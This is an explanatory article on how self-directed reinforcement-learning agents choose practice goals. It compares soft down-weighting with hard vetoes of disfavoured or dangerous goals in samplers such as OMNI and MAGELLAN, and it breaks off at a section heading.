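# Soft Reweighting and Hard Vetoes of Disfavoured Goals in Self-Directed Learning Agents

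## How agents that set their own goals choose what to practise

An autotelic agent is a learning agent that generates or selects its own goals and learns to reach them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) took the adjective from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal), and used it for machines that build up skills without an engineer setting each exercise. Most such agents use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. Their practice time is limited, but even a simulated kitchen offers endless goals, most of which are impossible, already mastered or pointless. The agent chooses among them with a goal sampler, a rule that sets the probability of each goal being practised next.

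A disfavoured goal is one that people, or a model that stands in for them, would prefer the agent not to practise. A designer can build this preference into the goal sampler in two ways. Soft reweighting multiplies the goal's sampling weight by a factor strictly between zero and one, so the agent still practises it, but less often. A hard veto prevents the sampler from choosing the goal while the veto stands. Both rules modify probabilities that another mechanism has already produced. That mechanism usually favours goals on which the agent is improving, and its details determine how much effect either rule has.

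### The practice loop

A household robot that trains in a simulated kitchen might have short instructions as its goals, such as "open the fridge", "fill the mug" and "slice the bread". The survey by Colas and colleagues defines a goal as a compact representation paired with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. For "fill the mug", the representation is the sentence turned into numbers, and the function checks whether the simulated mug contains water. All the goals that the agent can represent make up its goal space. A single neural network, the goal-conditioned policy, usually serves the whole space. It takes the current state and the goal as inputs and outputs the next action. Because all goals share the network, practising one changes the agent's performance at others, for better or worse.

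Practice runs in a loop. The agent, or a language model attached to it, generates candidate goals, unless the designer has supplied a fixed list. The sampler draws one, and the agent attempts it for an episode, which ends in success, failure or a time limit. The training procedure may then apply hindsight relabelling, which trains the policy as if the outcome the episode reached had been its goal. For example, if a robot tries to fill a mug but drops it in the sink, the episode can still serve as an example of how to put a mug in the sink. The agent's success rates are then measured again, and the sampler uses them to draw the next goal.

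*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) describes one such agent, which controls a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. The agent first draws a module, which is a family of goals such as pushing a cube or stacking one cube on the other, and then draws a target uniformly within that family. In one episode out of ten, it tests itself on a random module without its usual exploration noise and uses the result to update its estimate of its own competence. For training, it draws stored fragments of past episodes and assigns each to a module, which may differ from the one it was attempting. With probability 0.8, it also replaces the original target with an outcome that the arm reached later in the same episode. It then recomputes the reward and updates the policy.

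So the loop has two separate choices, what to attempt and what to learn from the record of the attempt. CURIOUS uses the same probabilities for both. If a designer lowers a goal's chance in the first choice but forgets the second, the agent can still learn that goal. Some loops lack the second choice. The algorithm published in *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) has no relabelling step, so the agent learns from each episode only under the goal it was attempting. OMNI adds an interestingness model, a language model used to judge whether a goal is worthwhile and different enough from what the agent can already do.

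### Dull, unwanted and dangerous goals

Zhang and colleagues built OMNI to deal with dull goals. In their example, a kitchen robot could spend its whole training rearranging cutlery. It keeps learning something from each slightly new configuration, so a sampler that rewards improvement keeps choosing that goal. People have other reasons to object to a goal, and at least two of them seem different in kind from dullness.

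A goal can be unwanted. For example, the robot could learn to open the drawer where the owner keeps medical letters. The owner does not want it opened, even though the drawer is no less interesting than any other and opening it breaks nothing. A goal can also be dangerous, such as putting a metal pan in the microwave and switching it on.

The argument for treating dull and dangerous goals differently rests on how much harm one attempt can do, and no experiment supports it yet. An attempt at a dull goal only takes up time. If one per cent of practice goes to dull goals, the agent loses about one per cent of its practice, and it may recover some of that, because a goal judged dull sometimes turns out to be a stepping stone, a goal whose mastery makes another goal reachable. This is a reason to leave dull goals a small chance of being chosen. On real hardware, a single attempt at a dangerous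 goal can do all the possible harm, and even a small chance per episode makes at least one attempt almost certain over a long training run. In simulation the attempt damages nothing, and the concern is instead that the policy keeps the skill after the robot leaves the simulator.

Unwanted goals are harder to classify, because someone may object to the attempt, to the skill or only to the wasted time. The owner of the letters might not mind the robot practising on an empty drawer. Owners also change their minds, which is a reason to prefer a rule that someone can reverse without retraining the agent.

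### Why samplers follow learning progress

The simplest sampler gives every goal the same probability. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, explain why this wastes effort when skills build on one another. If N tasks form a chain, each learnable only after the one before it, then only one task is learnable at any moment, and the sampler picks it one time in N. The agent therefore needs N times as much data to see that task as often as it would under a perfect curriculum.

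An agent can choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in its success rate on each goal. Learning progress is near zero for goals the agent has mastered and for goals it cannot yet begin to learn. Choosing goals of middling difficulty, say those with success rates between 20% and 80%, fails when chance limits the success rate. In Minecraft, for example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If one start in five is in a jungle, its success rate cannot exceed 20% however well it has learned the task. The sampler then keeps choosing the goal after the agent has nothing left to learn from it, whereas learning progress falls to near zero once the agent reaches that limit.

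Kanitscheider and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this on 107 Minecraft items, and counted an item as learned if the agent could obtain it on request more than 5% of the time. With uniform sampling, the agent learned 17 items. A bonus reward for picking up any item raised that to 43, and restricting the bonus to items the agent could not yet get reliably raised it to about 70. Replacing uniform sampling with the learning-progress sampler raised it to 82. Most of the total gain therefore came from the bonuses, and the sampler added about 12 items. Each figure also comes from a single run, since a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, and the team released the work as "partial". OMNI gives firmer support for the sampler, with ten runs per method. Its agent learned 55 tasks with the sampler and 4 with uniform sampling, in a set made up mostly of tasks it could never complete.

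### The sampler, step by step

OMNI uses an extended version of this curriculum. At fixed intervals, the training program tests the policy on every goal and recomputes the whole distribution. The following example traces these steps for one goal, "fill the mug", using invented numbers.

The program first corrects for luck. If the agent succeeds in 24% of tests, and random actions would succeed in 5%, the normalised success rate is

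(0.24 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.20.

Next come two moving averages. The fast one moves a tenth of the way towards each new measurement, and the slow one moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. Suppose they stood at 0.10 and 0.05:

fast = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.11

slow = 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.056

The gap between them measures the trend. If the success rate climbs steadily by one percentage point per test, the gap settles at nine points, then shrinks to zero if the rate stops climbing.

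Two snapshots of the success rate would be simpler, and Kanitscheider and colleagues show what is wrong with them. Let σ² be the average variance of a single success-or-failure result, n the number of results in each snapshot, Δt the time between snapshots, and μ″ the curvature of the true learning curve. The expected squared error of the estimated slope is then approximately

2σ² / (nΔt²) + ¼ μ″² Δt².

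The first term is noise, which grows rapidly as the snapshots get closer together. The second is the error from treating a curve as a straight line, which grows as the snapshots get further apart. The best spacing is the fourth root of 8σ² / (nμ″²), which differs from goal to goal and cannot be known in advance. Moving averages use all earlier measurements instead of two, but they still involve this trade-off.

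The program then passes both averages through the function

f(p) = (1 − c)p / (p + c(1 − 2p)), with c = 0.1.

This function leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and maps 0.1 to 0.5, so the lowest tenth of the success scale takes up half of the new one. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The designers wanted many skills at a passable level and had little interest in perfecting a few. The stretch also offsets some of the delay that the averages introduce, because it gives progress the most weight when the agent has just begun to succeed at a goal. For the mug, f(0.11) = 0.527 and f(0.056) = 0.348, so learning progress, the absolute difference, is 0.179, compared with a raw gap of 0.054.

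The shape of f helps explain the correction for luck. Consider a goal that random actions reach 40% of the time. Without the correction, the goal starts on the flat part of the curve, and raising its success rate to 46% changes f by less than 0.03. With the correction, the same improvement counts as a rise from 0 to 0.10 and changes f by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues added this correction to the older curriculum and tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with ten runs for each version. The corrected sampler did significantly better from halfway through training onwards.

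Because learning progress is an absolute value, decline counts as much as improvement. If the mug's fast average had fallen to 0.056 while the slow one still stood at 0.11, learning progress would again be 0.179, and the agent would return to the mug just as often. Kanitscheider and colleagues also ran a version that counted only improvement. It reached 79 items at its best, close to the two-sided version's 82, but it collapsed repeatedly. When the agent got better at finding saplings, the sampler sent it to the surface more often. There it improved at other surface items and so was given still more practice on them. Meanwhile its underground skills decayed, and the sampler did not give them more weight for decaying. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the underground items began to register as improving again, and the agent recovered them quickly.

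The function f weakens this safeguard for goals the agent knows well. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 changes f by about 0.015, a thirteenth as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. An agent can therefore lose much of a well-learned skill before the sampler reacts.

To turn progress scores into probabilities, the program first converts each goal's score to a z-score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The curve flattens at the top, which keeps one or two fast-moving goals from taking all the practice. It never reaches zero at the bottom, so a goal with no progress keeps some probability. Finally, OMNI multiplies by 0.001 the weight of each goal that its interestingness model labels boring, then rescales.

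How much probability an idle goal keeps depends on where the sigmoid is centred and how steep it is. Suppose the kitchen robot has 100 goals, of which ten, including the mug, are improving at the same rate and ninety are not changing. The improving goals then have a z-score of 3 and the idle ones have −0.33, however fast the ten are improving. The shares below are calculated from this invented pool.

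| Sigmoid | Each improving goal | Each idle goal | All 90 idle goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard slope | 2.0% | 0.89% | 80% |
| Centred on 1.28, standard slope | 3.6% | 0.71% | 64% |
| Centred on 1.28, 2.7 times as steep | 9.0% | 0.11% | 10% |

Uniform sampling would give each goal 1%. The top row follows the most literal reading of OMNI's written steps, which specify a sigmoid but no centre, and its shares are close to uniform. Kanitscheider and colleagues centre their sigmoid on 1.28, the point that cuts off the top tenth of a normal distribution. They aimed to put most of the weight on the goals with the most progress. Their main text reports 90% of the weight falling on about a fifth of the tasks, while their appendix gives the fraction as roughly a tenth. Concentrating the weight that much in this pool requires the steeper curve of the bottom row. Zhang and colleagues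 still got good results with OMNI's sampler, so either their program uses a steeper curve than the written steps imply or a mild preference for high-progress goals is enough. The choice of curve matters to anyone who wants to reweight a disfavoured goal, because an idle goal's share before any multiplier is applied is eight times larger in the top row than in the bottom one.

### Exploration floors

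In the sigmoid version the minimum share emerges from the shape of the curve and the state of the whole pool, and nobody sets it directly. Other designers prefer an exploration floor, a minimum probability that the sampler gives every goal, and they get it by mixing in some uniform choice. With N modules and learning progress LP, CURIOUS chooses module i with probability

ε / N + (1 − ε) × |LP of module i| / (sum of |LP| over all modules).

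The agent chooses modules uniformly at random for a share ε of its choices and according to learning progress for the rest. Colas and colleagues keep the uniform share so that the agent can check whether it is still competent at modules it has learned and persist with those that are too hard for now. Self-tests further raise the minimum practice each module can expect. They take up a tenth of all episodes and use random modules, so in the experiment with eight modules, each would get about 1.25% of episodes even if ε were zero. A self-test is a real attempt at the goal, so it may do harm when the module is dangerous rather than just dull.

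Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, trained simulated walkers on tracks whose obstacles varied continuously in height and spacing, so the goals could not be counted as separate items. Their method, ALP-GMM, scores each new track by learning progress, the absolute difference between the reward the walker just earned and the reward it earned on the most similar earlier track. It then fits two to ten overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the last 250 tracks and their scores. It draws 80% of new tracks from clusters with high average progress and the other 20% at random from the whole space. In the hardest setting for the learner, where the walker had short legs and most tracks were impossible, walkers trained with ALP-GMM mastered 14.9% of the test tracks, compared with 8.6% for an older progress-based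 method and more than 20% for a curriculum hand-built using expert knowledge. Random choice did significantly worse than any of the progress-based methods.

ALP-GMM depends more on its random draws than OMNI does on the sigmoid's tail. OMNI tests the policy on every goal at intervals, so it can detect progress on a goal that the agent hardly ever practises. ALP-GMM gets data on a region only by sending the walker there, so without random draws it could miss a region that had become learnable.

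Floors can also unintentionally undo a preference. If a designer shrinks a goal's weight with a multiplier and the program then chooses uniformly among 100 goals 20% of the time, that goal still gets at least 0.2% of practice, however small the multiplier. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the multiplier after the mixing or leave the disfavoured goal out of the uniform choice.

### Predicting progress over goals in language

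All these samplers need a success estimate for each goal or group of similar goals. Testing every goal, as OMNI does, takes too much computation when there are tens of thousands of them. Updating a goal's estimate only when the agent practises it takes little computation, but ignores transfer between goals. For example, a robot that learns to fill a mug has probably learned most of what it needs to fill a cup. Grouping goals by hand accounts for some of this transfer if an expert chooses the groups well.

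Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, replaced the table of success rates with a predictor. Their agent is a language model, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. A second copy of the model, with its own trainable add-on weights, reads the goal together with the scene, and a small network on top outputs the probability that the agent will succeed. The predictor trains on the 5,000 most recent attempts and their outcomes. The program also keeps the last 100 saved versions of the predictor, and estimates learning progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the newest and oldest versions' predictions. Since the predictor places similar sentences close together, an attempt at one goal also shifts the estimates for similar goals, including goals the agent has never tried. The sampler draws some goals uniformly at random and the rest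 in proportion to estimated progress, with the uniform share falling from 1 at the start to 0.2.

The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text world in which the agent picks things up and grows plants and animals. It grows a seed by giving it water, a young herbivore by feeding it a grown plant, and a young carnivore by feeding it a grown herbivore. A goal is an instruction plus a list of the objects in the scene. There are about 19.5 million such combinations, most of them impossible because the scene lacks an object the instruction requires. The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible, 16% were to grasp something, 3.2% to grow a plant, 0.7% to grow a herbivore and 0.1% to grow a carnivore.

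Over 500,000 episodes and eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category. Uniform sampling failed to do so, as did a sampler that tracked each goal separately from practice alone. A sampler with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, and Gaven and colleagues attribute its advantage to the floor. MAGELLAN's uniform part draws single goals, and four in five of those draws are impossible goals. The expert version draws uniformly from five groups, only one of which contains impossible goals. The published proportions imply that, at a uniform share of 0.2, the floor alone sends one episode in 5,000 to carnivore goals in MAGELLAN and one in 25 in the expert version. A floor of the same size can therefore protect a rare goal much better when it is uniform over groups than when it is uniform over single goals.

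The predictor estimated success well on goals the agent had never practised, with an average error in success probability of 0.11. The error was 0.09 for the sampler with expert groups and 0.53 for the sampler that tracked goals separately, which can only assume zero for a goal it has not seen. The predictor needed no extra test episodes. When the experimenters replaced every training goal with an unseen one partway through training, MAGELLAN continued almost as before if the agent was in the middle of learning something. If the agent had stalled and no goal showed progress, the predictor gave no advantage, and expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner. An ablation showed that the predictor must be free to reshape the language model's internal representation. When the team froze that representation, the agent got no further than growing plants. Gaven and colleagues caution against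 applying the results to real open-ended learning, because the model was small and the text world was controlled.

A predictor of this kind could keep estimating the agent's ability at a disfavoured goal that the sampler never lets it attempt, though the study did not test this. This would be useful because practising neighbouring goals can raise the agent's ability at the excluded one. The estimate would be least reliable for skills the agent has only begun to acquire. On unseen carnivore goals, the last category to be learned, MAGELLAN's average error was 0.30, and it mostly overestimated the agent's ability.

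## Soft reweighting of goals by a small multiplier

Soft reweighting adds one step to a progress-based sampler. If goal i has the progress weight wᵢ and the multiplier mᵢ, its probability of being practised next is

P(i) = mᵢwᵢ / (sum of mⱼwⱼ over all goals j).

In OMNI, m is 1 for interesting goals and 0.001 for boring ones. So if two goals have the same progress weight, the agent practises the boring one about once for every thousand attempts at the interesting one. The labels can change during training, so a goal may start with its full weight and lose most of it when the agent learns something similar.

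There is a theoretical case for multiplying. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) treats the choice of practice tasks as a decision problem in which each task has an importance and the aim is to end training with the highest importance-weighted performance. If practising one task changes neither the agent's ability at other tasks nor what it can learn later, the best task to practise next is the one with the highest product of importance and expected progress. On this reading, OMNI's multiplier sets the importance of tasks, so that an improvement at one interesting task is worth as much as the same improvement at each of a thousand boring ones. But tasks usually do affect one another, and OMNI's main experiment suggests that the effect can be large.

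### OMNI's test in Crafter

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment in Crafter, where the agent collects resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They used 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting a piece of coal, and 90 boring tasks that repeated these with larger numbers, such as collecting eight pieces. Another 1,023 tasks were too hard for the agent to complete. They trained each agent for 100 million steps. The table gives the median number of tasks learned across each sampler's ten runs.

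| Sampler | All tasks | Interesting tasks (of 15) | Boring tasks (of 90), by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 3 | about 1 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | about 46 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | about 68 |

The last column is approximate because it is the difference between two medians. The multiplier did what its designers wanted, since the agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks instead of 9. But the agent also learned about 22 more boring tasks than the agent with no penalty in its sampler. These penalised tasks account for roughly four-fifths of the total gain.

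Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows short written instructions, and it again did better than both uniform sampling and learning progress alone. In other Crafter tests, they added more kinds of dull tasks, including combinations of existing tasks and existing tasks reworded with synonyms.

In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt OMNI as part of a software library for training curricula. Their version matched the original code's success rates throughout training in Crafter. This is mainly a check on the programming, because they used the same game and nearly the same task list. Their progress sampler also derives from OMNI's published code, according to the library's *Learning Progress* documentation page.

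Sullivan and colleagues also tried a sampler that weights each task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so that tasks the agent completes about half the time get the most practice. In Crafter, this sampler did significantly better than learning progress alone, but adding OMNI's interestingness filter to it did not work well. They leave the reason open. Perhaps the filter partly makes up for a weakness of learning progress that the p(1 − p) sampler does not share. A designer therefore cannot assume that the filter's gain from 9 to 14 interesting tasks will carry over to a different sampler.

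### How the agent learned tasks it seldom practised

Transfer is the most likely explanation for the 68 boring tasks. An agent that can find and mine one piece of coal only has to keep going to collect eight, so practising the first task also improves the second. Transfer could also explain why the agent with no penalty learned fewer boring tasks, even though its sampler gave them full weight. That agent probably spent much of its time on variants of the interesting tasks it had learned. It never reached the remaining interesting tasks, so it could not learn their variants either.

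The agent could also have learned some boring tasks by practising them at full weight before the interestingness model labelled them boring, or from the little practice that the multiplier allows. If all 105 learnable tasks had the same progress weight and took up all the practice, the 90 boring ones would get 0.6% of it, or about 600,000 of the 100 million steps. About 6,600 steps per task seems too little to explain 68 learned tasks, although the real split was surely uneven.

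An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by fixing the labels from the start, setting the multiplier to zero and testing the agent on the boring tasks. If it still learned about 68 of them, transfer would be enough to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues' published code has no such variant. It offers uniform sampling, learning progress, OMNI and an oracle version, in which the experimenters' labels replace the language model's. The oracle also uses 0.001, and the paper's appendices report no tests of other values. The experiments therefore do not show whether 0.01 would have worked as well or 0 would have worked better.

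The Syllabus version may come closest to a test of a zero multiplier. Sullivan and colleagues describe OMNI as masking uninteresting tasks out of the distribution, and in programming a mask usually means a factor of zero. If their program used zero, its matching success rates would suggest that the choice between 0 and 0.001 makes little difference in Crafter. But they may have used "mask" loosely for OMNI's original factor, and they do not present the result as a comparison of multipliers.

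In Crafter, the multiplier reduces practice at a disfavoured goal but does not stop ability from spreading to it from neighbouring goals. This is welcome when the goal is merely dull, but discouraging for people who object to the skill itself. For example, the owner of a household robot may not want it to open the drawer with the medical letters, but if the robot practises on the cutlery drawer, it will probably be able to open both.

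Transfer can also run from disfavoured goals to favoured ones. In the full version of Pappalardo and colleagues' analysis, the value of practising a task includes the importance-weighted progress it causes on every other task, both immediately and later in training. They point out that OMNI's judgements leave these effects out. Their own method asks a language model before training which tasks would help with which others, and how strongly on a scale from 0 to 1. It then scores each task as

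progress × (importance + α × downstream potential),

where α controls how much the predicted benefits count. To find a task's downstream potential, the program looks at each unsolved task that it leads to. It multiplies that task's importance by the strengths of the links along the best route to it, applies a discount κ for every link, and adds up the results.

Suppose that the robot's designer gives "open the cutlery drawer" an importance of 0.001. Opening the drawer helps with "fetch a spoon" at strength 0.8, which helps with "stir the soup" at strength 0.5. Both of these goals have an importance of 1, and κ is 0.9. The drawer's downstream potential is then

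0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.04.

With α = 1, and ignoring a rescaling step, the term in brackets is about a thousand times what importance alone would give. The penalty has almost no effect until the robot can fetch a spoon. The program then removes the link from the drawer to the spoon, and the drawer's term falls back to 0.001. A designer might want this behaviour for a dull goal that leads to a useful one. For a dangerous goal it would be a serious flaw, because a useful enough consequence can outweigh any penalty.

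Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 written goals in Craftax, an extended version of Crafter. When the aim was to learn one particular task, the agent made substantial progress on targets where an agent guided by learning progress alone made little or none. Across the whole set, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could use learned behaviours as subroutines. The test did not involve disfavoured goals. The method also cannot represent a skill that people would rather the agent lacked, because an importance cannot be negative and the language model predicts only helpful links.

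### A penalty that depends on the other goals

A multiplier of 0.001 does not limit disfavoured goals to 0.1% of practice. The shares from here on are arithmetic from the published algorithm, applied to simplified pools of goals, and nobody has measured them in a training run. If m is the multiplier and R is the total progress weight of the disfavoured goals divided by that of the favoured goals, then

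disfavoured share = mR / (1 + mR).

With 15 favoured goals, 90 disfavoured goals and equal progress weights, R is 6 and the share is 0.6%. With 1,113 disfavoured goals, R is 74 and the share is 6.9%. Crafter would have that many if the model also labelled the 1,023 too-hard tasks boring, although in practice the agent makes no progress on those tasks, so the weights would not be equal. The example matters more for an agent that generates its own goals, because if it keeps inventing dull variations, their combined share rises even though the multiplier stays the same.

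R also rises when the agent stops improving at favoured goals. Suppose the program uses raw progress as the weight, and progress on the 15 favoured goals falls to a thousandth of the progress on the 90 others. The favoured goals then contribute 15 × 0.001 = 0.015 and the disfavoured goals 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, so the disfavoured share is 0.09 / 0.105, or about 86%. The difference in progress exactly cancels the multiplier, so the agent chooses among the 105 goals as if the sampler were uniform.

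Something like this could easily happen late in training, when the agent has mastered most of its favoured goals. If the other goals are just dull, there is not much wrong with practising them when little else remains to be learned. If they are dangerous, this is hard to defend, because the agent practises them most at the stage when it has the least reason to attempt them.

### Why the order of operations matters

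The sampler described in OMNI's text does not use raw progress, and it applies the multiplier last, after the z-scores and the sigmoid. In the example above, standardising gives the disfavoured goals a z-score of 0.41 and the favoured goals −2.45. A sigmoid centred on zero turns these into weights of 0.60 and 0.079. The disfavoured share is then

(90 × 0.001 × 0.60) / (90 × 0.001 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.079) = 4%.

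The sigmoid helps because it keeps the weight of the stalled favoured goals well above zero. But standardising also removes information about how far behind they are. When every goal within a group makes the same progress, the z-scores depend only on the sizes of the groups and on which group is ahead. So the share would still be 4% if the favoured goals progressed half as fast as the others, whereas with raw weights it would be 1.2%.

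A program can also apply the multiplier to the progress scores before standardising them, but this mostly undoes the penalty. Suppose that all 105 goals are progressing equally, so that applying the multiplier last would give the disfavoured goals 0.6% of the practice. Applying it first gives the favoured goals a z-score of 2.45 and the disfavoured goals −0.41. The sigmoid turns these into weights of 0.92 and 0.40, and since there are six times as many disfavoured goals, they get 72% of the practice. A smaller multiplier does not help, because multipliers of 0.1, 0.001 and even 0 all produce the same z-scores here. If a designer tried to exclude the disfavoured goals by setting their progress to zero at this stage, the agent would still practise them most of the time.

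The table shows how both cases depend on the sigmoid. It uses the three curves from the earlier discussion of idle goals and a multiplier of 0.001.

| How progress becomes a weight | Multiplier last, favoured goals nearly stalled | Multiplier first, all goals progressing equally |
|---|---|---|
| Raw progress, no sigmoid | 86% | 0.6% |
| Sigmoid centred on 0, standard slope | 4% | 72% |
| Sigmoid centred on 1.28, standard slope | 7% | 55% |
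| Sigmoid centred on 1.28, 2.7 times as steep | 92% | 6% |

The steep curve does worst in the middle column because it pushes the weight of the stalled favoured goals almost to zero. In the right-hand column it pushes down the disfavoured goals instead, so it does best of the three sigmoids there. The disfavoured goals' share is still ten times what the designer would get by applying the multiplier last. A curve that concentrates practice well on improving goals therefore gives the least protection when those goals are disfavoured.

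These details matter to anyone who copies OMNI because its published descriptions differ. The main text and an appendix apply the sigmoid before the multiplier, while the pseudocode multiplies raw progress. When the favoured goals have nearly stalled, following the text could give a share of 4%, while following the pseudocode could give 86%. The Crafter results do not show this difference because they count the tasks learned by the end, not the episodes spent on each kind of task.

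### Forgetting and exploration floors

When the multiplier reduces practice on a goal, the agent's skill at it can fade. OMNI's sampler counts that decline as progress, so the goal gains weight again.

For example, suppose the program uses raw progress, which is 0.1 on each of the 15 favoured goals and 0.001 on each of the 90 disfavoured ones. The disfavoured share is 0.006%. If the agent then starts to forget the disfavoured goals, and the forgetting registers as progress of 0.1 on each, their share rises to 0.6%. If progress on the favoured goals has meanwhile levelled off at 0.001, it rises to 38%. The agent might not need that much practice to recover the skills. Kanitscheider and colleagues found in their Minecraft experiment that occasional practice at old tasks was enough to prevent forgetting.

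A possible but untested remedy is to count only improvement for disfavoured goals and keep counting change in both directions for favoured ones. Kanitscheider and colleagues tried a one-sided sampler and found it unstable because it let the agent lose skills that the experimenters wanted. This problem matters less for skills that nobody wants. The remedy might still harm favoured skills that rely on the same abilities, and it would do nothing about a disfavoured goal on which the agent is improving.

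An exploration floor added after the multiplier can do more damage than forgetting, starting from the first episode. If 20% of choices are drawn uniformly from all 105 goals, the 90 disfavoured goals get 0.2 × 90/105 = 17% of practice from the floor alone. With equal progress weights, the other 80% of choices add about half a percentage point.

Applying the multiplier after the mixing does more than remove this problem, because it turns the floor into a safeguard. The 15 favoured goals together then have a probability of at least 0.2 × 15/105 = 2.9% before the multiplier, even when they make no progress at all. The disfavoured goals have at most the remaining 97.1%, which the multiplier reduces to 0.097%. After rescaling, their share cannot exceed

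0.097 / (0.097 + 2.86) = 3.3%.

So the same floor and multiplier guarantee either at least 17% or at most 3.3%, depending on which the program applies first. The 3.3% limit still depends on the numbers of goals, and would rise if the agent kept generating new disfavoured ones.

### A cap on the group's total share

A designer who wants a limit that holds in all these cases can set it directly. Let C be the largest acceptable disfavoured share and D the sampler's disfavoured share after every other step. If D is greater than C, the program multiplies the probability of each disfavoured goal by C/D and that of each favoured goal by (1 − C)/(1 − D). Otherwise it changes nothing.

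With a cap of 1%, the stalled pool with a share of 86% would spend 1% of practice on disfavoured goals and 99% on favoured ones. The adjustment preserves the sampler's relative weights within each group, so a disfavoured goal still gets more practice if the agent is improving at it quickly than if it isn't improving.

The cap is equivalent to a multiplier that the program recalculates whenever the pool changes. To get exactly 1%, the multiplier must be 0.01/0.99 divided by R. This is 0.0017 for the pool of 15 favoured and 90 disfavoured goals with equal progress weights, and 0.00014 with 1,113 disfavoured goals. If progress on each of the 15 favoured goals is a thousandth of that on each of the 90 disfavoured ones, it is 0.0000017. No fixed multiplier would suit all three cases. OMNI's 0.001 is stricter than necessary in the first and far too lenient in the last.

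Nobody appears to have tested a cap of this kind on disfavoured goals, although samplers that choose a group and then a goal within it already control group shares in a similar way. The program has to apply the cap last, because a floor added afterwards would break it. If the favoured goals have no weight, the formula would divide by zero, so the program needs a separate rule for that case. It could choose uniformly among the favoured goals or generate new ones.

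A cap on the group does not limit how much of the group's share any single goal can take. If the agent is improving at one of the 90 disfavoured goals and the other 89 are idle, a sampler based on raw progress can give that goal the whole 1%. This hardly matters if all 90 are variations on collecting coal. But if the improving goal is dangerous, such as putting a metal pan in a microwave, the designer would need a separate and much lower cap for dangerous goals.

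## Hard vetoes that remove goals from the curriculum

A hard veto gives a disfavoured goal a multiplier of zero. After rescaling, the allowed goals divide the freed practice in proportion to their progress weights. A multiplier of 0.001 stops suppressing a goal when progress on the favoured goals stalls, but a veto still works because zero times any weight is zero. The sampler must apply the veto last, as it would a soft multiplier. Most of the difficulty is in making the veto cover the right goals.

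### Three places for a veto

The simplest place to apply a hard veto is the goal sampler. This works for an agent with a fixed list of goals and requires only a label for each one. Someone could go through a kitchen robot's 100 goals in an afternoon and strike out those involving the drawer of medical letters or a metal pan in the microwave.

An agent that invents its own goals has no list of goals fixed in advance, so the program has to judge each goal when it appears and discard the disfavoured ones. The agent has not yet attempted the goal, so the program can judge it only by its description or by the code that defines it. A check for dull repetition also requires a record of earlier goals, and a check for danger requires a prediction of what an attempt would do.

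The program can also check a goal just before the attempt, when it has access to the current state of the world. "Switch on the microwave" is harmless with a bowl of soup inside and dangerous with a metal pan inside. A check that uses only the sentence must allow both or forbid both. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a strict version of this late check but does not implement it. A separate program, which the agent cannot modify, authorises each action before it runs and refuses by default. With that default, a gap in the rules blocks some useful practice instead of letting a dangerous action through.

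### The second interestingness check in OMNI-EPIC

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extends OMNI beyond a list of tasks by having language models invent each task and write the code that simulates it. The experiments used language models from 2024 and a simulated R2D2 robot that can move, turn and jump.

Each round starts from an archive of tasks that the robot has learned or failed to learn. The program picks one at random, retrieves the five learned and five failed tasks most similar to it, and shows them to Claude 3 Opus, which describes a new task in words. The same model then writes the task's code, including a reward and a test for success. If the code still does not run after five rounds of repair, the program drops the task. Next, GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the program discards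 the task before any training. Otherwise, the robot practises for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors.

The generator is already prompted to produce interesting tasks. Faldor and colleagues added the second check because the generator cannot read the whole archive at once and models are often better at judging ideas than at producing good ones.

In the run described in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check discarded 1, or about 4%. The instructions to GPT-4o help explain why this rate is so low. A task counts as interesting if it meets any one of five conditions, which are roughly that it is new, creative, fun to watch, useful or not too easy, so GPT-4o should reject only a task that fails all five. The generator's prompt asks for tasks that pose no harm to humans, but none of the check's conditions concerns harm, so a dangerous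 task could pass by being new.

No experiment tests the check on its own. The closest comparison removed both the check and the request for interesting tasks in the generator's prompt. The full system produced a more diverse set of tasks and more tasks that the robot learned and a language model rated as interesting. Faldor and colleagues report both differences as significant. However, the main diversity result comes from three runs per method, in which the program assumed that the robot could learn every task. An exact two-sided rank test on three runs against three cannot give a p-value below 0.1. The count of learned, interesting tasks relies on the same kind of judgement as the check. If the check discards only about one task in 23, the change to the prompt probably accounts for most of the difference.

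### Rejecting targets that the agent cannot reach

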